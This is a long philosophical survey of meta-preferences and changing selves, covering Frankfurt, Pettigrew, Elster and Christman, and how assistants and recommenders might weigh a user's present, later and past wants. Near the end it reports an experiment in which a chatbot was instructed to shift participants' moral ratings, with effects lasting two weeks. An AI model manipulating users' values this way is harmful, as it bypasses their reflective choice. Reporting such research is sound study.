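Because meta-preferences can be weak, as Franklin and colleagues warn, a system also needs a way to weigh them against the preferences they are about. Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, proposed one in a 2019 research agenda on combining a person's preferences into a single utility function. He starts with partial preferences, which are the small comparisons people make when they imagine two situations that differ in some respect. Maya might imagine laughing at a video and being stuck on a dull page, and prefer the first. The system would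 collect many such comparisons, weight each one by how strongly she holds it, and add them together. Her meta-preferences would increase the weight of preferences she endorses and reduce the weight of those she disowns. They could also change how the preferences are combined, with default rules for anything she had no view about.

Suppose a system takes the strength of Maya's preference for videos, 5, and subtracts the strength of her wish not to have it, choosing the videos if the result is positive and the book if it is negative. It would choose the videos if she is only mildly embarrassed, at 2, and the book if she seriously wants to change, at 8. But if the system tripled the weight of that wish, even her mild embarrassment would make it choose the book. Maya's preferences may not determine the right weight, so a developer might have to choose it.

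Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection of this kind in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argue that attempts to correct preferences, including by appeal to meta-preferences, rely on ideas about authenticity and a good life that come from outside the preferences. They would rather have AI systems represent what people value and why, using "thick models of value", though they acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical. Such a model might record that someone wants to be healthy in order to be there for their children.

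### Experiments with ideal preferences

For a 2023 study, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta and colleagues built recommenders that made personalised suggestions in real time, based either on what each person actually preferred or on what they ideally wanted to prefer. In an experiment with 6,488 participants, people who received suggestions based on their ideals clicked somewhat less, but felt better off and were more likely to say their time had been well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and said they were more likely to use it again.

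These results are encouraging, but most of them rely on what people reported. People who have just been offered things they think they should like may feel they ought to say the time was well spent. We also can't tell from Maya's immediate reactions whether months of such recommendations would bring her tastes closer to her ideals.

In a related 2025 study of Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that the platform's engagement-based ranking showed users more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced the number of angry and hostile posts but may have reinforced echo chambers. Wanting to see a post differs from wanting to want it, but the result still suggests that a feed based on what people say they want can have its own faults,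 since many people would rather not hear from the other side.

### Why should the higher want win?

Frankfurt's unwilling addict has two conflicting desires about the drug and a second-order desire about which of them to act on. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why the second-order desire should decide. It is also just a desire, so it seems only to add to the conflict. A person might not care about their second-order desires, just as the wanton doesn't care about his first-order ones.

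We could appeal to a third-order desire, but then the same question arises about it. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and replied that when a person commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question remains. Watson called this reply arbitrary because it merely rules out appeals to higher levels. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

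Frankfurt later suggested that the series ends when a person is satisfied with a desire, meaning that they have no urge to change it. This stops the regress, but people can also lose the urge to change a desire because they are exhausted or have given up. In those cases, their lack of resistance is a poor reason to side with the desire.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich, quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, thinks most people can realistically manage at most about three levels of wants above their ordinary ones. He describes a smoker called John who wishes he preferred not to smoke. John may find that he values this wish more than his preference for smoking, which adds to the pressure on him to quit, or that he values it less, in which case Stanovich says he has failed to ratify the wish. Asking John which he values more is a useful check on how serious he is. But a limit on how many levels people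 can manage only explains why the series stops, and gives no reason for the highest want to have authority.

Watson instead gives authority to what a person values, which he distinguishes from what they desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but he sees nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the principles and aims that they would give, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life.

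Watson also thinks that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should win. If Maya judges that reading is worthwhile, that judgement gives her a reason to read and explains why she wants her desire to read to win. Her meta-preference then matters because of that judgement, not because it is a higher-level desire.

This seems to be the best answer to the question of authority, and it affects what an assistant should ask. Maya may want to prefer books because she finds they help her understand other people. Or she may be unable to give any reason except that her sister reads a lot. The assistant has more reason to act on her wish in the first case, even if she feels it just as strongly in the second.

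### Borrowed, mistaken and outdated ideals

Watson warns that an attitude can sound like a value without being one. A man raised to believe that divorce is always wicked may feel guilty about leaving his wife, although he sees no justification for staying. If he told an assistant that he wished he didn't want a divorce, the assistant could easily mistake his guilt for his considered view.

In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson raises a more serious version of the problem. The citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* have been conditioned to be happy with their lives. They might well act on the desires they want to act on, so they could pass Frankfurt's test. Frankfurt himself allowed that people can form second-order volitions without thinking seriously about what is at stake. A test based only on how a person's present wants fit together will miss both the conditioning and the lack of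 thought.

Other meta-preferences rest on mistakes. In *Wanting to Want*, Alicorn describes Larry, who is gay and wishes he weren't. A commenter says Larry might wish this because he lives somewhere with very few gay or bisexual men, can't afford to move, and would find a partner more easily if his orientation were different. But the commenter argues that in Alicorn's story, Larry is confused about morality and afraid that he is doing something wrong. Either way, his meta-preference is a derived preference, and it could change if his circumstances or beliefs did. An assistant that let it settle what Larry wants would help entrench his confusion.

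Meta-preferences also go out of date. Ashton and Franklin think these are usually more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness may change the wish as well. This stability makes meta-preferences useful to an assistant with a long memory, but it could make an outdated one harder to notice. For example, Maya may have decided at nineteen that she should love difficult novels and never thought about it again.

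Acting on a meta-preference can change it too. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, points out that someone who develops more empathy will probably also form new views about how they should develop next. He compares this to water flowing downhill, which may end up in a nearby lake or run all the way to the ocean. The lake represents a person who is recognisably who they were, with somewhat more consistent preferences, and the ocean represents one who reflects little of where they began. An assistant that always followed the latest meta-preference could lead someone to the second outcome through steps they approved of one at a time.

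Some people want to be free to follow their whims, so an assistant should not assume that everyone wants to want books and salads. An assistant that respects this preference should let such people watch videos whenever they feel like it. Watson later conceded that people can wholeheartedly do something because it is fun, without judging it to be the best thing to do.

Maya may want to read more and also want to be free to do whatever she fancies. Frankfurt says a person with an unresolved conflict among second-order desires is in danger of having no second-order volition. If Maya has none, this view gives the assistant nothing to follow until she makes up her mind. The assistant could reasonably keep showing her the videos in the meantime.

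### How a system could learn a meta-preference

Maya's behaviour is ambiguous. If she watches videos every evening, she may think this is a good way to spend the hour, or she may wish she could stop. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), who showed that nobody can work out both a person's preferences and how rational they are from behaviour without adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

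The claim that a smoker wants to quit is also ambiguous. Steiner gives three things it might mean. The smoker might take a pill that ended the habit, might have the feelings and ways of talking that we associate with wanting to quit, or might try to stop an AI system from counting smoking as one of their real preferences. Any one of these could be true of a smoker without the others.

Choices can also provide evidence if the system looks at what Maya turned down. *Preference over preferences*, a paper in economic theory, treats a second-order preference as a preference about the act of choosing. Someone who wants to prefer the book values willingly giving up the videos for it. If Maya is like this, a book she picks while the videos are available should be worth more to her than the same book when she has nothing else to do. Someone who fears temptation, by contrast, would rather not have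 the videos available.

| Evidence | What it may show | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Maya says she wishes she preferred books | She wants her taste to change | She thinks it is the respectable answer |
| She would refuse a pill that made her love reading | She is content with her taste | She wants to change, but not by taking a pill |
| She tells the assistant to ignore her video history | She disowns the habit | She feels guilty after a long evening |
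| She picks a book while videos are available | She values giving up the videos | It was an unusually good book |

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell people what it has inferred about them. If it has concluded from someone's viewing that they like 1970s musicals, they could say that they don't, and it could then treat the viewing as an anomaly. This would be easy to build and would catch many errors. But people may disown a taste because it embarrasses them, and the recommender would then stop offering something they enjoy and have no real wish to give up.

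In separate work, Edelman proposes a structured interview about people's values to supplement what their choices reveal. An assistant could do something similar on a small scale by asking Maya why she wants to prefer books, once in the morning and once after an hour of videos. If she gives the same reasons both times, they are less likely to come from a passing mood.

It could then suggest a book she might like. If she reads it with pleasure, her wish was probably sincere. If she never opens it, that is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because Frankfurt's unwilling addict also fails every time. He differs from the other two addicts in how hard he tries to resist, so the assistant should consider Maya's efforts as well as her results. She may have set a time limit on the videos, or moved the book to her bedside table, and still watched until midnight.

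## Views that choose among the present self, the later self and all of them together

Meta-preferences can't settle a conflict between wants at different times if they change along with those wants. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers to have no children and is content with that preference. If they become a parent, they may prefer being one and be just as content with their new preference. The same may be true of Alice, who endorsed her caution when she made her rule and a year later endorses her appetite. An assistant then has to choose whether to serve Alice as she is now, the later Alice who will live with the result, or some combination of her past, present and future selves.

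Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her as she is. Police work leaves very little, so at present the idea frustrates her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs, and Aneri expects that if she joined the police she would come to value conformity more and like the work. Pettigrew gives her these utilities:

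| | Police officer | Conservation officer |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Aneri later, if she works in conservation | 3 | 5 |

### The present self decides

According to the present-aim theory, which Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons*, a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve the aims they have when they act. Under this theory, Aneri should choose conservation, by 5 to 3, unless one of her present aims is to please her future self.

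Parfit used this theory against the view that reason requires self-interest. On that view, people should care equally about all parts of their own lives, but need not care about anyone else's. Parfit thought that an egoist who asks why he should give something up for other people must also ask why he should give something up now for himself later. If the difference between himself and others matters, the difference between now and later may matter too.

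The theory doesn't make people reckless, because most people already care about their future, but it does allow some strange choices. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who briefly wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow, and thought it irrational to act on such a desire. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* replies that a theory based only on current desires can account for both prudence and choices like this one. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, grants Parfit's complaint that such theories can't easily explain why our future reasons sometimes have authority now.

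Hedden goes further in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He thinks that, for questions of rationality, your relation to yourself at another time is not importantly different from your relation to another person. In *Reasons without Humans*, a critical discussion, Lenman identifies two claims in Hedden's view. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and the second is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, learning that she would come to love police work should affect Aneri's choice only in the way that learning the same about a cousin would. She can still take her later self's wishes into account, but they have no special claim on her.

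People make plans and have to fill in the details later, which is a difficulty for Hedden. Someone who has decided to spend August in Italy must at some point choose a town. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one requirement that connects different times, the requirement to fill in the details of one's plans.

The argument from autonomy also favours the present self, but it concerns who may decide, not what is best. On this view, which many people associate with John Stuart Mill, others may advise a competent adult about her own life but may not overrule her. Even if Aneri's friends are right that she would be happier in the police, they may not enrol her. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. One problem is that the present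 self keeps changing. Alice is a competent adult when she makes her rule at breakfast, and she is still one when she cancels it at midnight, since hunger rarely makes people incompetent.

Pettigrew compares always following the present self to living under a dictator, because people could never escape their current values unless doing so happened to serve those values.

### The later self decides

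Aneri will make her choice in an afternoon and may live with it for thirty years, which seems a good reason to ask what her later self will think. People often reason this way. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the example of deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day to have worked, and concluded that she should work.

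Harman applies the same reasoning to a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad that she did. But it would be better for her to wait, and she can see this. Her later gladness will be reasonable, because people can reasonably be glad that someone they love exists, even if their own lives would have gone better otherwise. That gladness isn't a reason to have the baby now, though, when there is no child for her to love.

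The reasoning seems to depend on a principle similar to the one behind Arntzenius's averaging test. The principle is that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. Harman thinks a principle like this may hold for beliefs, which should match the same facts at every age. She rejects it for preferences, because we come to love different people, and what we can reasonably prefer changes as a result.

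The principle also fails in a case of Parfit's that doesn't involve love. A patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, the patient should choose Sunday. But a patient who wakes on Sunday unable to remember whether the operation has happened would naturally hope that it happened on Saturday and is over. An assistant that booked the Saturday operation to satisfy that hope would cause the patient more pain.

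Another problem is that Aneri will be glad whichever job she chooses. If she joins the police, she will prefer that job by 10 to 1, and if she works in conservation, she will prefer that by 5 to 3. Harman also has a case against choosing the job she will be *more* glad about. Mary has four children and can only just cope. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, yet if she had one she would find the thought of being without that child unbearable. If she stops at four, she will be only mildly glad, since prudence rarely causes such strong feelings.

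Harman accepts the reasoning in some cases. She would be glad she finished the paper because finishing it really was the better option. Later gladness is usually evidence that the choice was better, but not when it would come from attachment, from misleading evidence, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Aneri's gladness about police work may come partly from the last of these.

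This also affects what someone facing a transformative choice can learn from other people's experience. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman defends relying on what parents say about parenthood, but discusses the objection that they may be reporting gladness that their own children exist. An assistant that surveyed police officers would face a similar difficulty, and it might also miss people who hated the job and left.

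### Judging each life by the person who leads it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. His solution is to ignore how a person would feel about a life they never lead, and to count only how they feel about a life while leading it. Here are some invented figures:

| | Value of being married | Value of being single |
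|---|---|---|
| If they marry | 6 | 8 |
| If they stay single | 7 | 4 |

On Bykvist's view, we should compare what marriage is worth to the married person (6) with what single life is worth to the single person (4). So the person should marry, even though they will then wish they hadn't. By the same method, Aneri should join the police, which scores 10 against 5 for the alternative.

Pettigrew objects to a related approach, which is to assess each moment of a life by how far the person gets what they want at that moment. He thinks this makes it too easy to give up one's values. Aneri would have to accept any change in her character, however great, as long as her new values were easier to satisfy. He doubts that someone willing to accept this really values anything.

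The approach also gives the wrong answer about Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel. She knows from other writers that she will probably stop caring about this once the book is finished. So there will probably be no time when she has what she wants and still wants it, yet it seems quite reasonable for her to write the novel. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* counts cases like this, where the desire ends before it is fulfilled, among the unclear ones for theories of well-being.

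### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew wants every self to count, including the one making the decision. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew suggests that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. His rule has four steps:

1. List the ways things might turn out under each option, including what the person would value at each time.
2. Put the utilities of all the selves on one scale.
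3. Give each self a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and take the weighted average of their utilities for each way things might turn out.
4. Use these averages to calculate each option's expected utility, and choose the option with the highest.

In symbols, the value of option a is

V(a) = Σ_s P(s given a) × Σ_i w_{s,i} × U_{s,i}(a)

Here, s is a way things might turn out, i is one of the person's selves, w is the weight of that self, and U is how much that self values the outcome. P is the person's present probabilities. Pettigrew sees no need to average the selves' beliefs, because present beliefs should already reflect what the person has learned. But he thinks the other selves could fairly complain if only the present self's values counted.

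Suppose, as Pettigrew does, that Aneri ignores her past selves and is certain how each job would affect her. If w is the weight of her present self, the totals are:

- Police: 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w
- Conservation: 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5

| Weight of present self | Police | Conservation | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |
| 5/7, or about 0.71 | 5 | 5 | Either |
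| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Police |

She should join the police if her present self's weight is below 5/7. The threshold depends on how well the job would come to suit her. If police work would be worth only 6 to her later self, she should join only if her present self's weight is below 1/3.

Her answer may also depend on how likely she thinks police work is to change her. With equal weights and a 60% chance of the change, the police job is worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.1, slightly more than conservation. With a 50% chance, it is worth 4.75, slightly less than conservation.

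Averaging people's tastes can rule out an option that each of them expects to like. In Pettigrew's example, two people are thinking of seeing a film called *Washington*, which may be a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would rate a biography at 3 and a drama at −5, and Noni has the opposite tastes. Each is 75% sure that the film is the kind they like, so each expects 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 and would rather go than stay at home, which is worth 0. But the average of their tastes is −1 for either kind of film, so they would stay at home under a rule that averages tastes. The same can happen among one person's selves, so the rule's answer can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew's solution is to describe them in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about.

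### Putting different selves on one scale

The second step is harder than it looks because utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, can be given on different scales. We could halve the later police officer's figures from 10 and 1 to 5 and 0.5, and they would describe her preferences equally well. But police work would then score 3w + 5(1 − w), which is never more than 5, so the rule would never favour it over conservation.

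One proposal is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who imagined ever more horrible tortures would lower the bottom of his scale and so raise the value of a lemon ice cream. Another proposal is for Aneri to imagine being each of her selves and compare the experiences, but this is hardest when the change between them is large, which is when she most needs the comparison.

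Pettigrew prefers to compare differences. Aneri might judge that the increase in how much she values police work is as large as the gap she now sees between conservation work and unemployment. If that gap is 7, police work rises from 3 to 10. A second such judgement, about another outcome, is enough to put both selves on the same scale. This seems easier than measuring the strength of a desire directly. However, Aneri can best make the comparison after the change, and she needs it before she chooses.

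### Do past wants count?

Parfit wrote that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and that he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He asked whether this old desire gave him any reason to write poems after he had lost it. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to base their decisions partly on what they wanted ten years ago.

Pettigrew disagrees, though he rejects one argument for his own view. Bill, a lifelong atheist, values facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If we think he shouldn't call one, that may seem to show that his past values count. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has those values and is only tempted to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on her way home. It seems fine for Brenda to call a priest, because her values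 really have changed. Alice at midnight is like Bill, and the Alice who has come to care less about her health is like Brenda.

Pettigrew's own argument is about gratitude. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to help educate her, and hoped Roshni would go to university. Now that her grandmother has died, Roshni may reasonably let that hope affect her decision. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and also to study so that she would have another way to earn a living. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. She owes her university place to the work of her earlier selves, so Pettigrew thinks she may give their wishes some weight, and that people in her position are sometimes obliged to.

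Giving some weight to Blandine's past preferences may not change her decision. Suppose she used to value the band at 9 and physics at 3, and now values them at 2 and 8. If her past preferences have weight v and her present ones have weight 1 − v, the band scores 2 + 7v and physics scores 8 − 5v. The band scores higher only if v is more than half.

One could object that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hope, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that each earlier Blandine kept her values for as long as she existed. But Blandine made those sacrifices herself, and people can normally give up their own claims. To deny that she can, we have to treat her earlier selves as other people, which was also the weak point in Parfit's case of the Russian nobleman.

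### Weights that change with time

Pettigrew follows Parfit in giving more weight to selves with closer psychological connections to the present self, including shared values. These connections usually weaken over time, so selves further away in time tend to count for less. As a person ages, their distance in time from each of these selves changes, so the weights change even if the person learns nothing new.

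This may allow someone to take their money, as in Arntzenius's example of the orange juice and coffee. Pettigrew's example of Fernando, with some changes and invented figures, can show how. Fernando can leave part of his pension to charity or to his children. Leaving it to charity is worth 10 to him now and leaving it to his children is worth 4, but once he retires, charity will be worth 5 and his children 10. Suppose he always gives his current self a weight of 0.8 and his other self 0.2.

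| | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 |
| After he retires | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 |

If the money is due to go to his children, he will pay a small fee now to redirect it to charity. After he retires, he will pay another fee to change it back. Equal weights would prevent this, because charity would score 7.5 and the children 7 at both times. But equal weights would also give what he wanted at age six as much weight as what he wants at sixty.

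Pettigrew replies that being open to exploitation does not make a person irrational. This is plausible if a person is like a collective. Suppose two flatmates take turns controlling the heating, and a technician charges each of them to change the setting. They lose money, but neither is irrational, because each pays for something they want. But Fernando has only one bank account and can foresee both fees, so he has good reason to look for an arrangement that both his selves could accept, such as splitting the money.

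### Cheragh's novel

Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will fall short of them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. In invented figures:

| | Having written it | Not having written it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheragh now | 8 | 5 |
| Cheragh later, if she writes it | 4 | 6 |
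| Cheragh later, if she doesn't | 8 | 5 |

Whichever option she chooses, her later self will not endorse it, so she cannot decide by asking what she will be glad to have done. If her present self decides, she should write it, because that self rates writing at 8 and not writing at 5. Bykvist's method compares 4 for writing with 5 for not writing, so she should not write it. On Pettigrew's rule, where w is the weight of her present self, writing is worth 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w and not writing is worth 5, so she should write it if w is above 1/4.

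If she writes the novel and regrets it because writing has taught her to see faults that were always there, her later opinion of the book is better informed. If she doesn't write it, she will regret that because she believes the novel would have been good, a belief that trying to write it would have corrected. A friend who knows this cannot promise that she will be happy with either choice, but can warn her that regretting her choice won't mean it was wrong.

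### What an outside helper should do

In Alice's first example, the burger is worth 8 to her at midnight and the salad 6, but by her breakfast values they are worth −17 and 4. A helper who serves her present self orders the burger, and one who serves her later self refuses. If the helper takes a weighted average, with weight w on her midnight values, the burger wins only if 8w − 17(1 − w) is greater than 6w + 4(1 − w), which requires w to be above 0.91. So a helper who gives her breakfast values even a tenth of the weight should refuse.

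If Alice has instead come to care less about her health and will stay that way, the choice can depend on whether her past wants count at all. The burger is now worth 5.5 to her present and future selves and the salad 4, and only her past self objects to the burger. A helper who ignores past wants orders the burger, whether they serve her present self or her later one. But her past self objects so strongly that giving it a weight of just 7% makes the average favour the salad.

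Aneri may use such a calculation to make her own decision, but it doesn't follow that someone else may use it to overrule her. Suppose she gives her present self a weight of 0.8 and chooses conservation. She favours that self because she is closer to it than to the police officer she might become, a reason that a careers adviser doesn't share. An adviser who weighted both selves equally would get 6.5 for the police and 5 for conservation, and would conclude that she was wrong, even though she has made no mistake about the facts or the arithmetic and the decision is about her own life.

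One might reply that if later selves are like other people, a helper may protect them as we protect other people. Parfit held a similar view, that we ought to prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. Hedden's view doesn't commit him to this, because it concerns rationality and not what others may do to us. Most of us also let people take risks with their own futures, such as climbing dangerous mountains, that we wouldn't let them impose on a stranger.

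Elster's point that upbringing can produce the approval meant to justify it also applies to other helpers. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) discusses the temptation to justify a decision made for someone else by saying that they will be glad of it, when the decision may change who they become. The same problem arises for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Pettigrew discusses a worry that Paul shares with Cass Sunstein about judging a nudge by whether the person approves of it afterwards. They may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed their values. For example, an adviser could expect Aneri's thanks whether the nudge led her into the police or into conservation.

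Pettigrew uses his theory of changing selves to look for a better test. A weighted average of the selves' values would at least include what Aneri valued before the nudge. But the adviser would still have to ask her how much weight to give each self.

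## The view that it matters how a change came about

Suppose Aneri joins the police and comes to love the work. She may have found that she enjoys calming people down. Or her instructors may have kept her away from her old friends and mocked her until she gave up wanting to make her own decisions. Police work could be worth 10 to her later self either way, so Pettigrew's weighted average would be the same. She might also be content with her new values in both cases. But most of us would take her preference more seriously in the first case, because of how she came to have it.

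### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the story. In the literal version, the fox has talked himself into an unfounded belief, but the fable also fits a fox who stops wanting grapes. That fox has an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit the options available.

Elster objected to theories that judge a society by how far people get what they want. Once the fox has stopped wanting grapes, a fence around the vineyard does him no harm by this measure. But he stopped wanting them only because the fence kept him from getting them, so his indifference can't show that the fence is harmless.

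An assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose the fish restaurant stops delivering to Nadia's street, and a month later she says she never much cared for fish. If her assistant deletes fish from its record of her tastes, it won't tell her when deliveries start again.

People can also adapt their wants on purpose, which Elster called character planning. Mongin (1991) explains in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that Elster had in mind the Stoics and Buddhists, who train themselves to want what they can have. A Stoic and the fox may end up with the same wants, but the Stoic acted on a preference about what to want, while the fox's wants changed without his intending it. Elster discounted only the fox's kind of change.

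He also expected the two to look different from outside. The fox thinks less of what he can't have, whereas the planner learns to think more of what is within reach. Here are some invented figures for a fox who can reach berries and nuts:

| | At first | After running down the grapes | After learning to love berries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grapes | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Berries | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Nuts | 3 | 3 | 3 |

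In both cases the fox now prefers berries to grapes by 3. Mongin points out that Elster's distinction is hard to express in ordinary utility theory, because its scales have no absolute zero. Adding 6 to both 2 and 5 gives 8 and 11, and the two pairs describe the same preference. But the fox's opinion of nuts has stayed the same, so we can tell the cases apart by comparing grapes with nuts. He now ranks grapes below nuts if he has come to think less of grapes, but still ranks them above nuts if he has come to love berries.

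Elster suggested two formal signs that a person's wants are their own, and the fox shows neither. One is that the person still wants something they can't have, so they evidently haven't adjusted their wants to fit their options. The other is that their ranking of any two things doesn't reverse when the available options change.

Mongin shows that the two signs can conflict. Elster thought that people became more autonomous during the Industrial Revolution because they began to want a fairer industrial society than the one they had. But imagining that fairer society also lowered their opinion of the existing one, which in Elster's example reversed their ranking of existing society and pre-industrial life. So their wants show the first sign but not the second. Mongin also doubts that people before the Industrial Revolution could have ranked an industrial society at all.

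Patterns in a person's rankings may therefore not be enough. Mongin mentions a farmer who returns nostalgically to the countryside after working in the city. He may have learned by comparison that he likes farming better, or he may just be used to it. We would have to know what happened to him to tell which.

### Whether the person would accept the process

The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. This holds only if nothing interfered with their ability to reflect, and their reflection was reasonably rational and free from self-deception. Christman looks at the process that produced a desire rather than whether the person approves of having it, which was Frankfurt's question.

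This view gives plausible answers in the cases so far. If the fox noticed that he was disparaging the grapes to spare himself disappointment, he would probably be embarrassed and stop. The Stoic knows exactly what he is doing and approves. The Aneri whose instructors mocked her might say she doesn't mind, but they wore down the independence she would need to judge what they did.

Franklin and colleagues report a related view from Ben Colburn (2011), who objects to hidden influence because it prevents people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. His view rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and character planning.

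An influence can be hidden without being objectionable. Maya might laugh if she learned that a friend had spent a year playing jazz in the car to win her over. She might also object to an open influence, such as a salesman wearing her down over several hours. Christman's test seems better in both cases because it depends on what Maya would object to, not only on what she noticed.

Whether a person would object to an influence depends on her preference-change preferences, which are about how her wants are formed. An influence can go against these even when it satisfies a meta-preference. Suppose Maya wants to prefer novels to videos, and a recommender brings this about by showing her cruel jokes about people who don't read. She now has the taste she wanted, but she may still object to the method.

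Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. They think people have strong reason to favour methods that are not manipulative, are meant to serve their interests and help them towards their own goals. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls an influence manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. If Maya comes to like cookery videos because she keeps seeing them, her preference has changed, but that alone does not settle whether the change was permissible. It would be permissible for the recommender to suggest short, gripping novels after she asked for help, but the cruel jokes would be manipulation.

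### Every taste has causes that its owner did not choose

Nobody chooses all the influences on their tastes, so if a want counted only when the person had chosen its causes, no want would count. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and that the wording of a question can affect the preference it is supposed to measure. They add that many institutions shape wants deliberately. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

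Christman's test avoids this result because it depends only on whether the person would reject the causes. But Elster's worry about upbringing applies here too, since people judge the causes of their values partly by those same values. The requirement that nothing interfered with reflection handles the case of parents who punished their children for asking questions, but it is less effective when the parents were kind and never mentioned any other way to live.

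Probably no account can escape this problem completely. But an assistant can reduce it by asking a person, before it has had much influence on them, which methods of changing their mind they would accept. If Alice answers this at the outset, her answer will still have causes, but the assistant won't be one of them.

### People who adapt well

Illness and disability raise a more serious objection. Many people who become disabled report afterwards that their lives are good, often better than healthy people would guess. Suppose a keen runner loses the use of her legs. Two years later she plays wheelchair basketball, loves it, and says she no longer misses running. Her preference changed because running became impossible, so it looks like the fox's.

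An assistant that discounted her preference might keep sending her news of experimental surgery, assuming that she really wants to run. This would be insulting and probably wrong about what she wants. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has similarly objected that people tend to call disabled people's contentment adaptive because they already assume disability is bad.

Elster could reply that the runner has learned to value basketball rather than to belittle running. But she may well think less of running than she used to, and she may not have planned the change. Letting go of something out of reach is also often sensible. Christman's test handles her case better, since it makes her wants her own if she looks back over the two years and accepts how they changed.

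Her contentment is a good reason to serve the tastes she has now, but it isn't evidence that the local running track doesn't need a ramp. Elster's argument about the fence depends only on the second point. Similarly, Nadia's assistant can believe her when she says she doesn't want fish tonight and still mention that the restaurant is delivering again.

### Experiments on beliefs and attitudes

To apply this view to AI systems, we need to know whether and how they change what people want. Much of the research concerns beliefs. For example, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. If the model's facts were right, these people were updating on new information, and they could check the facts and keep their new opinion. The study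 provides almost no evidence about changes in taste.

Teng and colleagues' own experiment concerned moral judgements, which are closer to values. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency when the person's rating was above 5 and for severity when it was below 5. For four other acts, a second chatbot kept to neutral topics.

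| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for severity (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot chose its side based only on each participant's first rating, and would have argued the opposite about the same act with someone who started at the other end of the scale. So although participants may have heard some good arguments, their shifts don't look like updates based on facts about the acts.

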